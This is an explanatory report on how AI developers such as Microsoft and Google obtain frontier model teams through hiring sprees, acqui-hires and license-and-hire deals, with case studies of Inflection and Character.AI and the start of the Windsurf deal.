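# Hiring Sprees, Acqui-hires and Licensing Deals: How Fast AI Developers Can Build a Frontier Team

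## What it means to buy or hire a frontier AI team

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Very few organizations can build one. Since 2023, several large technology companies have had plenty of money and customers but a best model clearly behind the leaders'. Such a company, called a follower here, can spend years training its own specialists, or it can take a working team from another organization. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia have all paid for other companies' teams, at prices from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. The best-documented example is Microsoft's hiring of nearly everyone at the start-up Inflection AI in March 2024.

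### What the team does

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build one in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, describes the development of the largest from start to finish.

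The team first collected web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and used other models to generate about 10 trillion more tokens. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learned to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining uses most of the computing power, or compute, so a mistake there can waste a lot of it. The team therefore settled the main choices beforehand through small experiments. Mid-training followed, using 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, and increased the length of text the model could handle at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

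Post-training makes the resulting model useful. The team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions, including one for search and one for using software tools. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the outcome, and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The team then merged the five versions into one model, tested it, and corrected its weak spots with a last round of training on worked demonstrations. Post-training took 13.3 days of machine time, excluding data preparation, experiments and waiting for computers.

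Developers evaluate the model at every stage, because a change that improves coding may damage another ability. Every stage also depends on software that spreads one training run over a large cluster of chips. This software, together with the data pipelines, model designs and procedures, makes up a laboratory's training stack.

The order of the stages is public, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes nearly the same order for a different model. Most developers withhold their training data and full recipe, which both reports criticize. Even a full recipe leaves out a lot. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, set out to record the rest in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes a hidden bug in the code that split the model across chips and a run that the team had to restart after a trillion tokens. The playbook calls training a "learning-by-doing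 discipline", in which a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year.

Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, with a few more people for each added specialty. That is fewer people than the prices suggest. By comparison, dozens of contributors spent a year on BLOOM, an open model that Hugging Face helped to start after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, though they also had to build the software stack and the dataset. Because the estimate comes from people who had just trained a far smaller model, and concerns repeating something already done, it is weak evidence of how many people can work at the frontier itself.

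### Three ways to get a team quickly

In a hiring spree, a company recruits many specialists from rivals in a short time, each under a separate contract, as Meta did in 2025. The recruits receive salaries, bonuses and shares, while their old employer and its investors get nothing.

An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to obtain its staff. The buyer also gets the company's code, contracts and legal entity, and every shareholder receives part of the price. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, attributes the popularity of acqui-hires in the 2010s to social norms in Silicon Valley, where founders gained more prestige by selling a company than by quitting it and wanted their investors to feel fairly treated. Tax rules also encouraged these deals, because money paid for shares counts as a capital gain rather than wages.

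The newest form is the license-and-hire deal. The buyer hires the founders and chosen staff and pays the start-up for a licence to its technology, while the start-up continues to exist under new management. This kind of deal has several names. Hutchinson calls it a "pracquisition" because it is practically an acquisition. Fridman's *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (2026) uses "reverse acquihire", and Kevin Kwok's *The HALO Effect* (2025) proposes "HALO", for "hire and license out".

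To see who gains, suppose investors own 60 percent of a start-up, the founders and leading engineers own 25 percent, and the rest of the staff own 15 percent. The buyer wants only the founders and leading engineers.

| Route | Founders and leading engineers | Investors | Rest of the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring spree: $500 million in pay | $500 million | nothing | nothing |
| Acqui-hire: $1 billion for the shares | $250 million | $600 million | $150 million |
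| License-and-hire: $500 million in pay, $500 million licence fee | $625 million | $300 million | $75 million |

The bottom row assumes that the start-up passes the whole fee on to its shareholders. *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* (Walker, 2025) describes such a payout, made as a dividend. Compared with an acqui-hire for the same billion dollars, the people the buyer wants then receive two and a half times as much, and everyone else receives half as much.

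In practice, employees who stay can do worse than in the example, because venture investors usually have a right to recover their money before other shareholders receive anything. If the investors in the example had put in $400 million, and that right covered the licence fee, they would take $400 million of the fee and the rest of the staff would receive $37.5 million. Fridman reports that the equity of employees left behind often becomes worthless, and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, finds that investors and selected staff benefit first. Hutchinson notes that investors who came in early, at a low valuation, may still make a good return, while those who bought near the peak may do little better than break even.

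Hutchinson argues that buyers who mainly want the people still pay for a licence to head off lawsuits from investors, who could otherwise accuse the founders and the board of betraying their duties by walking out. Microsoft gave a different but compatible reason to Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Microsoft argued that a licence left its new employees free to use what they knew without the risk of being sued. The CMA records this argument in its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's Hiring of Certain Former Employees of Inflection* (2024).

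License-and-hire deals also save time. In the United States, companies must notify the authorities of a large acquisition and then wait, normally up to thirty days and much longer if an investigation follows. Buyers have treated license-and-hire deals as exempt because the company itself isn't sold. Fridman thinks the law may well cover them anyway.

### Measuring how fast a follower catches up

Mobilization time is the number of months from the start of a team-building effort to the first model close to the frontier. Lag is the number of months between a leader first reaching a given level of capability and a follower reaching the same level. Both require a measure of capability. A common one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. Harder tests are more informative about the strongest models, and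 Epoch estimates each test's difficulty from the results of many models. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leader is at 130 and gains one point a month. A follower is at 120, which the leader passed ten months ago, so its lag is ten months. The follower hires a team to reach 130 and succeeds fifteen months later. In that time it has gained ten points, but the leader has gained fifteen and is now at 145. The leader was at 130 when the hiring began, so the follower's lag has grown to fifteen months even though it hit its target.

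The new team then speeds up. In month 24 it releases a model that scores 150. The leader is at 154 by then and passed 150 in month 20, so the lag is four months. If "close to the frontier" means within six months, the mobilization time is 24 months. Counting only to the first release would give 15 months, but that model was no closer to the leader than the old one.

The invented pace roughly matches Epoch AI's finding that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Real lags vary a lot. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

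A gap in points does not convert neatly into a gap in months. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models (which anyone can download) trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and by four months, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier moves in jumps, so a strong release can suddenly widen the gap in points even though the leader passed the follower's level only recently.

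A real contender is a developer that releases models near the top of independent rankings over successive generations. One good model is not enough, because leads are short. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023, but no later model held first place for much more than three months.

Scores can also be compared only within one version of an index. Epoch AI refits the whole scale whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. GPT-5 mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5, scores 141.96 on one Epoch AI page and 145.59 on another. The difference of 3.6 points equals about three months of progress at the recent pace. Taking the leader's score from one page and the follower's from the other could create or erase an apparent lag of that size. Even on a single page, the margins of error are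 wide, and the range for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, is about 148 to 159.

### What might hold a follower back

One possible limit is that too few people can do the work. Fridman argues that few researchers have experience with the most advanced systems, and that companies focus on talent because the supply is so small. She relies largely on press reports of the bidding. Very high pay shows that rich companies want the same people, but it does not quite show that nobody else could do the job. If scarcity is the limit, a laboratory that hires top researchers should improve soon afterwards, the one that loses them should get worse, and it should matter little whether they arrive together or one by one.

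Another possibility is that the crucial asset is knowledge that is hard to transfer. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down, and often cannot. Some is organizational, meaning that it is spread across a group's routines, tools, code and working relations, and no single member has all of it. In the Inflection case, the CMA similarly argued that if Microsoft had gathered the same assets from separate sources, it would have missed the benefit of a team with "shared know-how and ways of working" that could start at once. This was a legal finding about whether Microsoft had acquired a business, and the CMA did not measure how much faster such a team works.

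If organizational knowledge is the limiting factor, a team hired together should do better than equally talented people hired one at a time. New teams should first have to rebuild a training stack, so their first model should take longer than later ones. A license-and-hire deal should also work better than a hiring spree, because the license can cover the team's existing code. However, much of this knowledge is now public. *K2-Horizon* comes with its training data and 17 code repositories, and Hugging Face advises every team to start from a proven design, which already includes years of corrections by others. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, built its K2 model on a design by its competitor DeepSeek.

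Compute may matter more than either. The CMA lists it as a key input, along with expertise and data, and counts it among a developer's largest costs. The supply of chips limits small experiments as well as the final training run, so it limits how often a team can try something and learn from it. If compute is the main constraint, a lesser-known team with a very large cluster should do well, while a famous team should stall if it doesn't have enough chips.

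These predictions are hard to separate in practice, because the companies that can afford star researchers also own the chips, which help to attract them. Fridman notes that Meta reportedly promised some recruits a set number of processors for their own research. The most useful evidence comes from companies that had plenty of one ingredient but had to wait for another.

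## Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection AI was two years old when Microsoft hired most of its staff. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman had founded the company in March 2022 to build what they called a personal AI. Its chatbot, Pi, ran on Inflection's own models. Microsoft was already an investor and had given the company a credit line. The two companies had a letter of intent by 1 March 2024, and Microsoft announced the hiring 18 days later, on 19 March. American law normally makes the buyer of a large company wait longer than that, 30 days, before completing the purchase.

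### The five contracts

The CMA's decision describes five agreements. In the first, Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's entire staff, and nearly everyone accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.

Microsoft also paid for a licence to the intellectual property that Inflection held on the day of the agreement. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection kept its code and models and could license them to others.

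In a third contract, Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft over the hiring in return for a separate fee. The job offers depended on this waiver. Hutchinson's explanation that buyers pay for licences to avoid lawsuits from investors therefore fits the waiver better than it fits the licence.

The fourth agreement enlarged Inflection's credit line and removed restrictions on how the company could use the money. Under the fifth, Microsoft lent some of its new employees back to Inflection for engineering and technical support during a transition period. Inflection still owned everything it had built, but its new staff needed help from the people who had left, which is fairly good evidence that those people took some of the know-how with them.

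Microsoft also got access to computing clusters. Inflection had worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build what Inflection called one of the largest clusters in the world.

The price was about $650 million, according to press reports. The CMA removed all prices and headcounts from its published decision, so the figure can't be checked there.

### Why a team can count as an enterprise

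British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and it defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. A company that only hires people and buys equipment on the open market acquires "bare assets", which fall outside the law. Microsoft argued that it had done only this, because each employee had resigned individually, no job offer depended on anyone else accepting, and Inflection still controlled Pi and its own future.

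The CMA used a test from a Supreme Court ruling on the ferry company SeaFrance. It asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have bought piece by piece, and whether the extra value came from the pieces having already worked together. It answered yes to both, because the team brought shared projects and habits and could start at once. It considered the form of the employment contracts irrelevant, since the core of the team had moved either way.

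The CMA concluded that the team had carried on Inflection's consumer work inside Microsoft. It relied on Microsoft's board papers of 12 March 2024, a transcript of the meeting at which Suleyman told his staff about the deal, and planning documents from before and after it. Most of the quoted wording is blacked out in the public version, so outsiders cannot judge how strong this evidence is. The CMA also held that the team and its know-how would have been enough without the licence or the clusters.

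The CMA still needed a second ground for jurisdiction. Inflection's British revenue was too small, so the CMA used market share, measured by visits to chatbot websites. Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection together had 60 to 70 percent of British visits in February 2024, well above the required 25 percent. Almost all of those visits were to ChatGPT, which the CMA attributed to Microsoft because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi had at most 5 percent each.

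The CMA decided that it could examine the deal, then cleared it on 4 September 2024. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of the 14 compared, and its share wasn't growing. Inflection had promoted Pi's emotional intelligence, but many competitors hardly knew the product, and the CMA thought they could copy its features if customers came to want them. Microsoft seldom mentioned Inflection as a rival in its internal documents. Potential business customers saw nothing distinctive in Inflection's models.

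The clearance concerned Inflection's products, and the CMA accepted that Inflection's engineers and managers were talented. However, one witness said that other teams were just as capable of building what Inflection had built. This is weak evidence against the idea that Microsoft bought something it could not have got elsewhere.

In November 2024, Germany's Federal Cartel Office similarly considered the deal a merger under German rules, but it could not review it because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany. American authorities later looked into similar deals.

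Inflection stayed in business under a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling AI to businesses. It offered its Inflection 2.5 model to other companies, including through Microsoft's cloud. In August 2024 it limited how much free users could talk to Pi to save computing power. It also let them export their conversations.

### The limit in the OpenAI contract

Microsoft had hired a team that could train large models, but it had promised OpenAI not to train the largest ones. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the companies' agreement barred Microsoft from pursuing its own artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. The agreement also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the bar on AGI ran until 2030.

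Suleyman confirmed the restriction in November 2025. Storyboard18 (2025) reported that under the old agreement Microsoft had focused on supplying compute, refining OpenAI's models and building only smaller models of its own. This matches Microsoft's 2024 statement to the CMA that the former Inflection staff were working only on projects centred on Copilot.

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract in October 2025. OpenAI announced that Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with others. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so, a compute limit would still apply, but it was far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

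In November 2025 Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team within Microsoft AI. A further revision of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI in 2026 removed the AGI clause and gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, according to The Decoder.

### From MAI-1 to MAI Code 2

The new division's first large language model, MAI-1-preview, came out in August 2025, before the contract changed. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It entered the text ranking in thirteenth place on LMArena, a public site where users compare anonymous answers. That was a respectable start for a new team but well short of the frontier.

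MAI-Thinking-1 followed on 2 June 2026. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes a model with about a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), 35 billion of which are active for any one token. The team pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as K2-Horizon, using roughly 8,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Faults and slowdowns took up 51 hours, or a tenth of the running time, which implies that pretraining took about three weeks. The largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 chips.

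The report compares the finished model with rivals, using the scores that their developers published.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 73.5 | 73.1 | 80.8 | not reported |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder repairs) | 52.8 | not reported | 53.4 | 57.7 |
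| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 46.0 | 46.4 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

At the launch, recorded in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Suleyman emphasized the third row, where MAI-Thinking-1 nearly equals a Claude model that was then four months old. The other rows put it only level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025. Since Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, MAI-Thinking-1 was perhaps a year behind the leaders on these tests. The technical report acknowledges that the model "does not lead the field".

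Microsoft also paid raters from an outside company, Surge AI, to compare answers to 1,276 tasks. The raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model, in 49 percent of comparisons and preferred Sonnet in 45 percent. MAI-Thinking-1 won 43 percent of comparisons against the larger Opus 4.6 and lost 52 percent. Its advantage over Sonnet came from conciseness and style; the two were about equal in accuracy and completeness.

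Microsoft came closer to the top in image editing, where its MAI-Image-2.5 ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard in June 2026, with a score of 1403 against 1389 for Google's Nano Banana 2. The ranking is independent, but it covers only one narrow skill.

On 15 October 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, which had finished pretraining but not post-training. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips. That is about three and a half times as many chip-days as the previous model's run.

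Suleyman told employees the same day that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had used a quarter of the compute. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, and that Microsoft made the comparison privately, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claims about performance or compute.

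A partial check came in November, when Microsoft reported its model's score on a test set from OpenAI, a competitor. The score was for log-perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories report. It measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819, according to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*. GPT-4 had scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models were below 0.8. Suleyman now described his model as "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, a more modest claim than the one he had made to staff.

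Microsoft released seven models on 17 November 2026, a few days before that score came out. The most relevant is MAI Code 2, a programming model. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that it achieves 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price, and 96 percent of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5 percent of the price.

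Microsoft made these comparisons itself, and a ratio of scores does not show how many months separate two models. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, also warns of a "cliff" in the model's results on another coding test, SWE-Atlas. MAI Code 2 looks like a strong and very cheap product, but it is not yet enough to make Microsoft a real contender.

### Two ways to count the months

Microsoft's mobilization time depends on both the starting date and the model that counts as close to the frontier.

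| Model | Months since the hiring (March 2024) | Months since the contract changed (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-1-preview, August 2025 | 17 | released two months earlier |
| MAI-Thinking-1, June 2026 | 26 | 7 |
| MAI-Base-2, October 2026 | 31 | 12 |
| MAI Code 2, November 2026 | 32 | 13 |

MAI-Thinking-1 was probably too far behind the frontier to count. MAI-Base-2 is the first plausible candidate, and it gives a mobilization time of 31 months from the hiring or 12 months from the contract change. Both figures are provisional because MAI-Base-2 was unfinished when Microsoft announced it. Measuring to a finished product would mean using MAI Code 2 as the endpoint, which adds a month, but that model covers only programming.

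The 19-month difference is the time the team spent under the old contract. Counting from the hiring makes the team look slower than it was, because it assumes Microsoft was free to build a frontier model during those months. Counting from the contract change in October 2025 makes the team look faster than it was, because by then it had already trained MAI-1-preview and could prepare data, write training software and run small experiments without coming near the limit.

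Those small experiments were a large part of the work. For MAI-Thinking-1, the team tested design changes on a series of models, the smallest with 365 million active parameters, and kept only the changes that still helped at larger sizes. A cap on the largest training runs would not have stopped most of these experiments.

Without such a contract, the same team would therefore probably have needed between 12 and 31 months. The Microsoft case alone cannot narrow this wide range. Meta's hiring spree, which began in 2025 without a comparable restriction, gives a cleaner measure of the time needed.

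### Where the progress came from

The Inflection team supplied the leadership and probably much of the early engineering. The later models also resemble Inflection's earlier work in two ways. Inflection designed its models to perform well with relatively little training compute, and Suleyman claims the same for MAI-Base-2. Pi was known for short, supportive answers, and raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet for its conciseness and style. These similarities are weak evidence of Inflection's influence, since other laboratories also want efficient training and pleasant answers. The technical report credits only "The Microsoft AI Team", so it doesn't show how many of its authors came from Inflection.

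The licensed code was probably less important by 2026. The CMA had already observed that intellectual property in this field loses its value quickly unless a capable team keeps developing it. MAI-Thinking-1 uses an attention design that follows Google's Gemma 3 and other components from Nvidia and DeepSeek, most of them published after the Inflection deal. During reinforcement learning it generated answers with SGLang, an open-source program. Microsoft needed people who could choose among these public methods and make them work together at scale.

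After the Inflection deal, Microsoft also hired about two dozen people from Google DeepMind, which Suleyman co-founded, according to press reports in July 2025. Any of them could have contributed to the 2026 models, and public sources don't distinguish their work from the Inflection group's. Because Microsoft did both, its experience is weaker evidence of whether hiring an existing team works better than assembling one person by person.

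Compute explains only part of the team's progress. On paper, a GB200 chip does about two and a half times as many calculations per second as an H100. By that measure, the cluster for MAI-Thinking-1 was only about a third more powerful than the one for MAI-1-preview, although the newer model was much better. The comparison is rough, because the team may have run the newer cluster for longer and the contract may have held MAI-1-preview back, but it suggests that better methods and experience also mattered. The pretraining run for MAI-Thinking-1 was larger than the team's earlier ones yet lost less time to faults, as one would expect if the team was learning to operate its own training stack. MAI-Base-2 came only four months after MAI-Thinking-1 but used twice as many chips, so it is hard to separate the effects of experience and hardware.

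Access to OpenAI's technology is the hardest contribution to judge. Few companies trying to catch up with a leader have ever seen so much of its work. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's model architecture, weights (the trained parameters), and code for running and fine-tuning models. It also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first, according to terms quoted by Willison, a programmer who has followed the AGI clause.

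Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation, meaning it did not teach the model to imitate another company's, and that it tried to remove AI-generated text from the pretraining data. The team did use OpenAI's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, but OpenAI had already made it public. The team chose it because it fitted Microsoft's existing tools, although Microsoft's own tokenizers had done somewhat better in tests.

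Microsoft's information about OpenAI could still have helped in subtler ways. Engineers who know how a leading model was built and how well it predicts text can skip experiments they would otherwise have to run. Suleyman's private comparison in October 2026 shows that Microsoft used the information at least as a yardstick.

But the access alone had not been enough. Before the contract changed, The Decoder reported that Microsoft was struggling to replicate OpenAI's models, even though it had been OpenAI's partner since 2019 and had employed the Inflection team since 2024. The old compute cap may explain some of that difficulty. The rest would be consistent with the idea that a laboratory's files are much less useful without the people who made them, which is also why Inflection had to borrow back its former engineers even though it still had all its own code.

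## Google's deals with Character.AI and Windsurf

Google has also licensed technology and hired the people who built it, but from a much stronger position than Microsoft's. Its main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was already training the Gemini family of large models with its own training stack, on chips that Google designs. In August 2024 Google made a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion with Character.AI, a chatbot company. In July 2025 it agreed to pay about $2.4 billion in a similar deal with Windsurf, which made a code editor with a built-in AI assistant.

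### The price of a returning researcher

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000 as roughly its 200th employee, according to Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese account of his career. In 2017 he and seven others published the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. He and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, then helped build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. They left in 2021, frustrated that Google was slow to turn such work into products, and founded Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters.

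On 2 August 2024 Character.AI announced that Google would receive a non-exclusive licence to its language models and that both founders would rejoin Google (Cai, *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*, 2024). *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that thirty of the company's roughly 130 employees, all from the research team, went with them. About three quarters of the staff therefore stayed, whereas nearly everyone at Inflection had left for Microsoft.

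Character.AI's investors received $88 a share, roughly two and a half times the price in the last funding round. That round valued the company at about $1 billion, so the payout implies a value of about $2.5 billion, which fits the reported total. Employees received the same price in cash for shares they had already earned, and would receive it for the rest as they earned them. Character.AI used Google's money to buy out its investors and then distributed ownership of the company among its employees, according to CosmicTaco's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, a forum summary of a *Financial Times* report. The staff who stayed therefore did about as well as they would have in an ordinary sale, and also gained ownership of the company.

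The $2.7 billion comes to about $84 million for each of the 32 people who moved. That overstates what Google paid per person, since much of the money went to investors and to staff who never joined Google. Shazeer probably made hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026).

### Gemini before, during and after Shazeer

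Shazeer became a technical co-lead of Gemini. Accounts differ on how far behind Google was when he arrived. Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) describes Google as having fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. However, an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro reached first place on LMArena on 1 August 2024, the day before the deal. A model can please LMArena's users without being the best at hard tasks, so Neowin's description and the ranking may both be right.

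Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index, provides better evidence for 2026. It ranked Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's newest model at the time, first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It ranked Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

| Date | Gemini's standing | Shazeer |
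|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | first on LMArena (Gemini 1.5 Pro, experimental) | at Character.AI |
| March 2025 | first on LMArena (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | at Google for nearly 8 months |
| November 2025 | first on LMArena (Gemini 3 Pro) | at Google for 15 months |
| June 2026 | often outside the top five on various leaderboards | leaves after 22 months |
| October 2026 | first on the Intelligence Index (Gemini 4 Carbon) | at OpenAI |
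| November 2026 | third on the Intelligence Index (Gemini 4 Neon) | at OpenAI |

Huxiu credits Shazeer with leading Gemini to match ChatGPT on many tests, and IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer* reports that he was widely credited with helping to close the gap. Neither account separates his work from everyone else's, which would be hard to do because Google credits more than 3,000 people for Gemini 2.5 alone.

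Gemini's place in the rankings has not closely matched his moves either. It had already reached first place on one ranking without him, and it slipped while he was co-leading it. In June 2026 Kahn found Google's best models behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Google was planning to release Gemini 3.5 Pro that month, but its next model above the small, fast "Flash" class was Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, more than seven months after the last one. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported that Google first gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis scored it at 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

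Google made its largest gain of the year after losing Shazeer. This is some evidence against the scarcity theory, which holds that a handful of exceptional people determine a laboratory's results. It is limited because Argon appeared only 15 weeks after he left. The main design decisions come before pretraining, which alone took Microsoft more than five weeks for MAI-Base-2, so Shazeer may well have helped to make them for Gemini 4. The models that Google began designing after June 2026 will be a better test, as will the ones OpenAI designs with him.

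Google could also have been right to pay so much even if Shazeer never changed Gemini's rank. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on compute, and one person's idea lets it do the same work for 10 percent less. That saves $1 billion a year, enough to repay $2.7 billion in under three years. Shazeer's published work includes several ideas of this kind, such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Google could use those ideas without hiring him because they are public, so it was paying for his next ones. It was also paying for his judgment about which ideas to pursue, his experience running enormous experiments, and his ability to attract other scientists, which Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes as the less visible assets of top researchers.

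A laboratory's way of making decisions affects how much of that judgment it can use. Before he first left Google, Shazeer is thought to have written an anonymous memo criticizing the company as bureaucratic and slow. Kahn reports that current and former employees still described the culture that way in 2026. According to Huxiu, conversational products that Shazeer proposed after his return still needed reviews by several departments, and each round took months. Huxiu presents this as his reason for leaving again, but he hasn't publicly given one. Large share awards were probably also available at OpenAI, which was preparing to go public.

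He announced the move on 18 June 2026. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, welcomed him as head of architecture research. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) describes the job as research into methods of building models. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Google's shares fell by more than 5 percent the following Monday. Kahn attributes the fall to the departures, but stock markets were falling worldwide at about the same time, and the fall is at most evidence of what investors feared.

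For $2.7 billion, then, Google got 22 months of Shazeer's work, a licence to technology from 2024, and the researchers who came with him.

### What became of Character.AI

Most of Character.AI's staff stayed, including those who ran the product, The Decoder reported at the time in *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. But the company soon stopped building large models. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, previously its top lawyer, told the *Financial Times* that it had become "insanely expensive to train frontier models", according to EM360Tech. Character.AI focused instead on adapting open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, to its chatbots.

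Character.AI and its investors had presented the company as a "closed loop", in which conversations with users would keep improving its own models. Futurism points out that giving up those models undercut the case for its value, and that the company had always struggled to earn revenue.

The app kept running for two years on other developers' models. Families sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the app. On 18 September 2026 Character.AI announced in *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026) that its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, was joining Disney as chief technology officer and expected members of the technical team to follow. Less than a month later the company filed for bankruptcy, which it blamed on "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

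Disney then offered $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney had already hired the chief executive, so the result looks much like a smaller version of Google's deal. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company called Smirks and Pangs won an auction for the brand, website, apps and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. A court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026.

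The two bids add up to about 2 percent of what Google reportedly paid. The lawsuits and weak revenue would have reduced the price in any case, so the low bids don't show that nearly all of Character.AI's value left with its founders. There is better support for the narrower conclusion that about 100 people could keep a popular chatbot running with models that anyone can download. Competing at the frontier required more money than the company thought it could raise, and it would have needed that money even if Shazeer had stayed.

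### Three days in July

Windsurf, formerly called Codeium, had about 250 employees in 2025. Early that year, the venture firm Kleiner Perkins was in talks to lead an investment that would value it at $2.85 billion. The talks ended because Windsurf had agreed to sell to OpenAI for $3 billion instead, according to *More details emerge on how Windsurf’s VCs and founders got paid*.

News of the planned sale came out in early May. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, promised a "big announcement" for the next day, but none came. One obstacle to OpenAI's purchase was its contract with Microsoft, which also limited what Microsoft could train. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* explains that the contract would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology, and Microsoft sold a competing programming assistant, GitHub Copilot.

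OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate with Windsurf ended on Friday, 11 July. Data Phoenix reports that Google reached its own agreement with the company within hours. Google hired Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and, according to Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition*, roughly 40 others. It also took a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology, but no shares in the company and no control over it. The recruits were to work mainly with Google DeepMind on agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming task over many steps instead of only suggesting the next line.

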